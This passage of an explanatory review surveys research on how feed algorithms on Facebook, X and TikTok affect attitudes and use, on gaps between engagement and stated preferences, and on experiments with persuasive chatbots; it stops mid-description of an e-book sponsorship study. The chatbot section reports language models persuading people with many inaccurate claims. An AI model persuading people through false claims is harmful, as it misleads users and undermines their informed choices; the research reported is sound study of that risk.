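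The researchers had preregistered eight measures of attitude, publishing their choice of measures and analysis before they had the data. None changed significantly. Seven of the estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and an effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th to the 51st percentile. The eighth, which covered votes and opinions of candidates, was less precise. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every measure.

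People in the treatment group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. These reactions are the closest thing the study has to a measure of taste, and they don't suggest that seeing fewer such posts made people want them less. However, the posts that remained may have been the more appealing ones.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that, in another of Meta's experiments, removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

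Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the ranked feed in the experiment differed from Facebook's usual one, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranking around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues had found 41 percent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 percent in roughly the same period, so the temporary changes may account for much of the difference. Their criticism mainly concerns what people saw, but a comparison with Facebook's usual feed might also have produced different results for attitudes.

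### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Everyone in the Meta experiments already had a ranked feed, so the researchers could only remove or alter it. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to test the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off, without needing X's cooperation.

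The researchers recruited American adults who said they used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76 percent used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. The main analysis covers the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Of these, 85 percent said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

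The table shows the effects in standard deviations. The first column of results compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The second compares people who left the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
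|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Party allegiance and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

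An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who did not switch. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime.

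Democrats' views hardly changed, and the effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The study also tested several outcomes, which increases the chance of a false positive. This is less of a concern because a single measure combining all the questions about policy and current news still shows a clear effect (p = 0.004).

A shortage of participants does not fully explain the lack of an effect from switching the algorithm off. About three times as many participants started on the algorithm as on the chronological feed, so the estimate for switching off was more precise than the one for switching on. For the combined measure, the reported figures imply a 95 percent interval from about −0.03 to 0.06 for switching off. If leaving the algorithm had undone the shift that joining it caused, the estimate should have been near −0.12.

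### Why the effect did not reverse

To see what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their chronological and ranked feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. News organisations supplied 27 percent of posts in the chronological feed but only 11 percent in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 percent. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 percent, and that of liberal posts only from 32 to 33 percent.

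The ranked feed also included posts from accounts people did not follow, and some people began following those accounts. By the end, 12 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The clearest increase was in follows of conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of account people followed.

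Suppose Ruth follows 20 guitarists in a chronological feed. She tries the ranked feed, which shows her street pranks, and follows five of the pranksters. When she goes back to the chronological feed, it includes their posts too. If every account posts equally often, a fifth of her feed is now pranks, although no algorithm is choosing them.

Gauthier and colleagues looked only at the chronological feed that each person saw or would have seen, because its contents depend on whom the person follows and not on the ranking. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher than for people who had never switched to the algorithm. These figures come from the few hundred participants who ran the extension at the end, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

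New follows probably explain only part of the change in opinion. The share of people following any conservative account rose by about 4 percentage points, while the share who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable rose by 5.5. Posts the algorithm inserted into the feed presumably influenced some people who followed nobody new.

The asymmetry could also reflect differences between the people in each group. People had to opt in to the chronological feed, and those who did were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control, that could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one.

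### Reconciling the two platforms

In the Meta experiment with the chronological feed, people gave up an algorithm they were already using, as in the second column of the table. The results for that comparison are consistent across the two platforms. Gauthier and colleagues argue that Meta's participants may have kept their views because they still followed the accounts that the algorithm had led them to.

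They also cite experiments in which people left Facebook and so lost those accounts too. Leaving reduced political polarisation in 2018 and the reported net vote for Trump in 2020, though the 2020 result missed the preregistered threshold for significance. These findings fit the explanation but support it only weakly, since people who leave Facebook also lose advertisements and friends' posts, and gain spare time.

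Facebook also showed people much less politics than X did. About half of the posts in X's ranked feed were political, compared with 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. The two studies classified posts differently, but the gap is too large for that to be the only explanation. Even a big change to a Facebook feed may therefore have changed little of the political content people saw.

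Timing may also matter. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that opinions are especially hard to change during a bitterly contested presidential election, and the X experiment took place more than a year before one. The choice of questions could also hide an effect. Neither platform's algorithm affected affective polarisation, but X's changed views on current events. A measure of polarisation can miss such a shift because the distance between the two sides stays the same if everyone moves one step to the right.

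To test directly whether a ranked feed has most of its influence early on, researchers could randomly assign new users to a ranked or a chronological feed from the day they join. Nyhan and colleagues call for experiments on new users because their own could not capture the effects of earlier years on Facebook. Their results were no different for people who had joined more recently, which counts slightly against the idea, although their experiment changed the ranking instead of removing it.

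### Feeds ranked to reduce hostility

A feed ranking designed to change how people feel about the other party can do so, although X's standard algorithm did not. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to rearrange people's X feeds as they loaded. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the experiment involved 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024. Moving posts hostile to the other party or to democracy down the feed reduced affective polarisation, and moving them up increased it. The reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale after ten days.

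*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers chose two new ranking systems and selected three more through a competition. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension applied one of the five systems, or none, to the desktop feeds of 9,386 people.

| Ranking system | What it changed | People | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
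|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | 1,312 | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | 1,400 | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of each party | 1,391 | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value | 1,433 | Not significant |
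| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum, up to 15 percent of the feed | 1,444 | −0.044 |
| None (control) | Left the platform's own ranking in place | 2,729 | – |

The researchers preregistered ten outcomes and planned to analyse the five systems together. Three outcomes changed significantly. Affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties on a 100-point scale narrowed by 1.5 points. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the change reversed the equivalent of two and a half years of growth. People felt warmer towards the other party, but also cooler towards their own. The new rankings did not significantly affect empathy between the two sides, support for political violence, mental health or knowledge of the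 news, even among people whose feeds contained more news.

The finding on polarisation is more credible because the estimates for all five systems pointed in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a change of similar size. Statistical significance alone would be weak evidence, since chance could easily produce one significant result among ten outcomes.

People also spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If a company has tuned its feed to maximise viewing time, that time should fall when outsiders rearrange the feed, as it did on Facebook. The result for X suggests that its standard ranking did not maximise desktop use. X may have been optimising for something else, such as advertising income or use on phones, which the extension could neither change nor measure.

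The third significant change was that people reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The decline came mainly from two systems, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these systems may have replaced posts people valued, or that news and surprising political content are sometimes unpleasant. Reducing hostility therefore did not necessarily give people a feed they liked better.

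These two experiments had benign aims, but they show that whoever controls a feed's ranking can push political feelings slightly in a chosen direction. The participants had agreed to take part in research, whereas ordinary users might not know that a company had made such a change.

### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports an experiment in which, unlike in those described so far, the feed also adapted to how people responded. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to discourage late-night viewing. It recruited 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

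The platform randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the score of the reminder clips for these users:

score = usual predicted score + b

The bonus, b, applied only until a user's feed had included one reminder, so the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical user's daily feed. The researchers analysed 100,000 people from each group. Over the eight-day campaign, 18 percent of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

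Across the whole campaign group, late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Total use remained about 1 percent higher for six weeks after the campaign ended, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher after eight weeks.

The paper also estimates that late-night use rose by 93 percent among people who received a reminder because of the campaign. That figure is probably too high, because it divides their extra viewing by the average for users in general, a third of whom never opened the app at night during the experiment. People had to be awake and watching to receive a reminder, so their usual late-night viewing was presumably well above average.

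The main result, an increase in total use, is better supported. The researchers treated each person's eight days as separate observations, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. But even if every person had behaved identically on all eight days, the increase would still be more than four standard errors from zero.

The researchers argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and that it adjusted their feeds when the reminders corrected this. In support, they found that the campaign changed the mix of recommendations for weeks. Games, anime and sport gained share, while news, books and music lost it. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already saw before the campaign.

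The researchers also considered whether the clips had worked as advertisements for the celebrities or the platform. They found that people became more likely to watch what the app recommended in most categories, whether or not they related to celebrities. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, stayed the same. Both findings are evidence against advertising as the main cause, though the researchers do not rule it out.

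Some details fit the paper's explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by 1.5 percent during the campaign and 0.6 percent afterwards, compared with nearly 4 percent for games in both periods. The paper also reports that celebrity recommendations increased most for people who had previously received a moderate number of them, but the differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Alternatively, the extra late-night viewing may have caused some of the change in the feed. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later may have received more of what it usually offers at night.

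The researchers had no survey data showing that these tastes already existed, and the records would look similar for someone who acquired a taste for gaming videos after seeing more of them for several weeks. The records also do not show whether people were glad to have stayed up.

The episode is also a warning to anyone who wants to use a feed to help its users. The platform tried to reduce late-night viewing while its recommender was still learning to increase engagement, and the recommender trained on every response to the campaign.

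### Effects that spread beyond one user

In the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, each person's feed changed while nearly everyone else's stayed the same. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that this design misses an important effect. People who post learn which messages the ranking rewards with attention, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. An experiment that compares individual users cannot detect this change, because both groups choose from the same supply.

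Users' clicks also affect what other users see in their feeds. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a mock news site with hundreds of participants. Each person saw a ranked list of articles, clicked on one and could then highlight it, similar to a "like". Their choices changed the ranking for later participants.

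In the model behind the site, an ordinary click adds 1 point to an article's popularity and a highlighted click adds 1 + η, where the operator chooses η. At the highest setting, η is 100, so one highlighted click counts as much as 101 ordinary ones. People with more extreme views highlight more, which pushes the articles they like up the list. More moderate readers then click on those articles more often, partly because people tend to choose whatever is near the top. A second setting controls how much the rankings shown to left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each depend only on that group's clicks.

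In the experiment, a ranking that strongly rewarded highlighting and separated the groups led people to read more extreme articles than a ranking with neither feature, and it widened the gap between what the left and the right read. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people read, not what they thought afterwards, so a moderate reader who clicked on an extreme article may have done so only because it was listed first.

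Such effects could make a change to everyone's feed more powerful than the same change for a few thousand volunteers. Stray and colleagues expect their own rankings to have a larger effect if everyone used them, because creators would adapt to what the new system rewarded and users who became less hostile would share less hostile posts. No experiment on a real platform has tested that prediction.

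### From attitudes to lasting preferences

Most of the survey questions in these experiments measured beliefs or feelings. Whether someone considers the Trump investigations acceptable depends partly on what they believe about them, so better information might change their mind. Giving priority to crime or immigration is closer to a preference, but someone could also give crime priority after seeing reports that it is rising, even if their underlying concerns haven't changed.

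The studies also provide little evidence about how long changes last. The attitude surveys took place while people were still using their assigned feeds. Gauthier and colleagues describe the influence of X's algorithm as persistent, but they infer this from the different effects of switching it on and off. They did not take people off the algorithm after seven weeks and survey them again later. The campaign study followed people after the intervention ended but recorded only their use of the app.

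These experiments also don't show that a platform gained engagement by changing what its users wanted, which is the incentive the simulations explored. Switching on X's algorithm increased both engagement and conservative views, but it could have increased engagement by showing people more engaging posts and changed their views by showing them more conservative ones. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Evidence for the incentive would have to show that people used X more because their views had changed.

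All of these feeds learned from ordinary behaviour, and none used a neural signal. If the researchers' explanation of the sleep campaign is right, the recommender learned by showing people videos that it would otherwise have left out, and richer readings of users would not have replaced that.

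## Audits and self-control studies: does engagement measure what people want?

A feed that learns from behaviour treats use as evidence of what people want. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference, and one they report a stated preference. Several studies have found that the two often differ, even when people's tastes haven't changed, so raising engagement may not serve users.

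### Two selves and a bowl of potato chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest hopes someone will take it away.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user carries on automatically. The researchers call p the "moreishness" of the content. If the impulsive self loses interest, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gains an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. For a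 user who opens the app, this gives:

expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the reflective self wants, and the second covers those the user watches after the reflective self wants to stop.

Suppose Ruth wants 20 clips on an average evening (q = 0.95), with v = 1.5 and W = 1. If the clips are not moreish, she watches 20 and her benefit is 10. If the app switches to clips with a moreishness of 0.9, she watches 29 and her benefit falls to 1. If it instead finds clips that interest her for longer, so that she wants 29, her benefit rises to 14.5. The app records 29 clips in both of the last two cases, so the count doesn't show which self kept her watching.

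The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all. Once moreishness passes about 0.91, Ruth's expected benefit is negative and she quits. An app that increased moreishness for as long as engagement kept rising would therefore reduce her expected benefit to zero, and then she would abruptly stop using it.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy, so any failure to do so comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from greed. They also prove that engagement is a good guide to what users want when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They compare this case to a host refilling a bowl of salad.

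The model assumes that only the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, which philosophers dispute. Some psychologists also doubt that self-control is a contest between two systems, and describe it instead as a single, continuous comparison of reward, effort and the alternatives. On either account, people can make choices in the moment that conflict with goals they care about more.

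Users can try to correct the feed by ignoring content that tempts them. Shirali (2025) models this in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* and finds that it works only for users who look far enough ahead, because they give up some immediate enjoyment each time they ignore something. A small, deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes correcting the feed considerably easier.

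### What Twitter's ranking promoted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference among 806 American Twitter users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking, keeping them hidden during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

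Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed and the emotions they felt. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, which was the measure of stated preference. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
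|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and people felt worse about those opponents after reading them. These were immediate reactions to single tweets, whereas the feed experiments measured lasting attitudes.

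Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Users said the tweets it showed them were only slightly better overall, and that the political ones were worse. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted, and it was misleading for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. But attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a real feed built this way might look different.

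### Other ways of asking

Later studies have found similar gaps. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When participants built a feed for an imaginary user, they chose more reliable sources and found it more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. The researchers had selected participants who showed a gap, and people may favour a feed they built themselves, so the study is more useful for understanding the gap than for measuring it.

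*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, videos that users reported as unwanted had the same distribution of watch time as other videos. When users reported a video only the second time they saw it, they had watched more of it than usual, perhaps to check it before complaining. A system that relied on watch time would have counted the extra viewing as interest.

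Asking people what they will like can produce better predictions than a site makes on its own. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that members of the film site MovieLens predicted their own ratings of films they had not seen more accurately than the site did. The method of asking also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted in 48 percent of cases, and the baseline feed in 29 percent. A structured manual method did not do reliably better than the baseline.

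### Limits people set for themselves

One objection to stated preferences is that people can state them without acting on them, and may describe the tastes they would like to have. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether people would act to restrict their own phone use. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

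A randomly chosen 60 percent of participants could set a daily time limit for any app on their phone. Changes took effect the next day, so raising a limit gave no extra time that day. Most people could "snooze" a limit, some only after a delay of up to 20 minutes. Surveys encouraged participants to choose limits that matched their ideal use, but setting them was optional and unpaid.

During the experiment, 89 percent set limits below their previous use on at least some days. In the final three weeks, which began three weeks after the last survey, 78 percent still had such limits. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting feature for three weeks.

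The limits would have cut previous use by 53 minutes a day if people had kept to them. Actual use of the six kinds of app fell by only 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, mainly because people snoozed their limits. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone. The snoozing fits the two-selves model, in which the reflective self sets a limit in the morning and the impulsive self overrides it at night. But a plan made in advance is not always wiser than a later choice, and some people may have snoozed a limit for a good reason, such as a message from a friend.

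The researchers also offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as habit formation, in which using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow.

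This is some of the best evidence from real people for the assumption in the simulations that use can change later demand. It does not show which content changed demand, or whether people's tastes changed or only their routines. Habit formation is not necessarily harmful.

The researchers combined the two experiments in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, caused 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The researchers measured the 22-minute fall directly, though it might have been smaller if the surveys had not guided people through setting limits.

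### Differences between people and sessions

Individual results varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief that revisits the experiment, estimates that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The brief also cautions that the data predate the rise of short-video feeds and were collected early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, giving up Facebook or Instagram for another five weeks improved people's well-being by only about 0.05 standard deviations. As the brief points out, people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it.

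Researchers can also measure regret one session at a time. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 young people through 1,445 social media sessions over a week. The gap between the time people meant to spend and the time they thought they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. Regret was also higher at night and after people had used productivity apps. Ruth may not regret watching videos for an hour if she planned to, but 40 unplanned minutes could bother her if they replaced her guitar practice.

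### Automated accounts on TikTok

Researchers can also study a feed without asking users what they think of it. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues created 68 automated accounts and recorded what TikTok showed them (*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, 2026).

The researchers assigned each account an interest in US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory, and gave most accounts one side to support. The software first searched for suitable videos and watched 25 of them in full, liking and bookmarking each one. After waiting a day, it spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's "For You" feed, for 15 days in most cases. A language model checked each video's description and audio transcript against the account's assignment. The software watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped almost everything else within two seconds. On most accounts,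 it also treated cooking videos as matches, which gave the researchers a neutral topic for comparison.

The researchers measured three kinds of drift over time:

- the share of recommendations that matched any of the account's interests, including cooking;
- the balance between the polarising topic and cooking, from +1 (all polarising) to −1 (all cooking);
- the balance between the two sides of the polarising topic, also from +1 to −1.

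When accounts started with both cooking and a polarising topic, about 70 percent of their recommendations soon matched their interests, but nearly all of those were cooking videos. Results varied more among the 32 accounts that started with only a polarising topic, eight for each topic. In total, the climate change accounts received 6 videos about their topic, the vaccine accounts 126, the flat earth accounts 735 and the US politics accounts 5,117. Cooking videos gradually came to dominate the climate change, vaccine and flat earth feeds, while political videos remained a large and stable share of the US politics feeds.

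Accounts that supported one political side mostly received videos from that side, with no drift over time. Four further accounts responded equally to both sides for nine days in January 2026. They received mostly left-leaning videos, and the balance moved slightly further left, from about −0.7 to −0.8. Pecher and colleagues note that political events at the time could explain this. Results from only four accounts are also weak evidence of a lasting bias.

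The audit found no general tendency for TikTok to push accounts towards increasingly polarising material. However, the accounts were new and their only neutral interest was cooking, so TikTok might treat established users differently.

Automated accounts are useful because their programmed preferences do not change, so any drift in the recommendations must come from the platform, such as its software or the supply of videos. For the same reason, researchers cannot use them to learn whether political videos persuade people, bore them or leave them regretting the time they spent watching. An account's responses also shape its feed, so a person who tired of politics after two days would have seen different recommendations.

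### Would a brain signal widen the gap or narrow it?

A neural engagement signal could measure impulse more accurately than clicks do. Ruth's behaviour reflects both selves, because she sometimes stops to think before tapping or closing the app. A headset that measured how strongly each clip grabbed her attention would pick up less of that deliberation. The app could then estimate each clip's moreishness, in the model's sense, and choose the clips that made it hardest for her to stop.

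Brain signals might instead narrow the gap by revealing when Ruth was bored. *Brain Topography Adaptive Network for Satisfaction Modeling in Interactive Information Access System* (Ye, 2022) offers some support for this. It used EEG to estimate how satisfied people were with search results and recommended videos, and the estimates improved search rankings and predictions of video ratings.

Regret is probably harder to detect than boredom, because it depends on what else the person could have done. Ruth's response to a dog rescue video might be identical whether she had skipped her guitar practice or had nothing planned. Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict regret before each session began, using phone records and a smartwatch that measured heart rate, movement and skin temperature. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from phone records alone scored 0.732, and adding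 the watch data raised this only to 0.740. A headset might do better, because the watch did not measure brain activity and the researchers did not use it to detect regret during a session.

A headset's effect would probably depend on whether engineers trained its software to predict viewing time or what people later said about how they had spent their time.

The *EEG-SVRec* (2024) dataset offers a starting point for finding out. Researchers recorded EEG while people browsed sequences of 20 to 30 short videos, which they could like or swipe away. After each sequence, participants rated every video for interest, immersion, pleasantness and other qualities. These ratings came too soon to show what people would think of the session a few days later.

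A study that could decide between the two possibilities would have people wear headsets at home for several weeks and state before each session how long they meant to watch. A few days later, they would say which clips had been worth their time. Researchers would then randomly assign them to one of four feeds:

| What the software uses | Trained to predict viewing time | Trained to predict later judgements |
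|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Feed A | Feed B |
| Behaviour and EEG | Feed C | Feed D |

If people watched more with feed C than with feed A but rated the time less highly, using the brain signal would have widened the gap between engagement and what people want. It would have narrowed the gap if people given feed D were more satisfied later than those given feed B. Comparing feed D only with feed A would be misleading, because any improvement might come from asking people what they thought rather than from using the brain signal.

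Before the study began, the researchers would also need to record what participants wanted from their evenings. Otherwise, a feed that gradually made Ruth stop minding her lost guitar practice would appear to have satisfied her.

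## Experiments with persuasive chatbots

A persuasive chatbot is closer than a feed to a closed loop around one person, because each message it writes responds to what that person has just written. Researchers have tested such chatbots mainly on political opinions, asking people for their views before and after a short conversation. They instructed the chatbots to persuade and did not reward them for holding attention, so the experiments show how far conversation can change people's views but not whether a chatbot optimised for engagement would try to change them.

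### The more claims, the better

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 19 language models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

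The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of its effect remained.

The researchers also compared different instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values moved opinion less than either.

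The gain in persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. However, the false claims may not be what persuaded people, since telling one model to invent information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive.

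### Conversations with voters

Opinions about candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations increased support for the candidate the model supported by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs had an effect of more than 10 points.

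Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before national elections in Canada, with more than 1,500 people, and Poland, with more than 2,100. According to Science in Poland, the effect in Canada was nearly three times that in the United States, but fell by more than half when the model could not cite facts and data. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. They also could not change the subject, as they might at home.

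Even the American effect was larger than the usual effect of political advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) similarly found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements across two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

### Debaters and canvassers

At first, it was less clear whether models could also outperform people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared newer models with stronger human persuaders. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The control group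 discussed a neutral subject with ChatGPT.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Change in opinion, compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
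| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | Instructions to use facts | 13 to 14 |

The debaters chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but they took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

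The slowed-down AI could still respond to whatever each person wrote, so its usual advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it says rather than from understanding the person better.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

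The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. The 2,888 participants talked with a canvasser or an AI, or had a neutral chat, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

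### Changed opinions and changed wants

A person who comes to support a policy after hearing 37 claims about it may want the same things as before but have new beliefs about how to get them. The importance of factual claims in these experiments suggests that much of the change was in people's beliefs rather than in what they wanted.

People's actions can also change without any change in what they want. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation of about seven minutes with a chatbot made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than a neutral chat did. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas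 the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The chatbot seems to have led those supporters to act on a preference they already had.

A shopping experiment comes closer to testing what people want. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book to keep.

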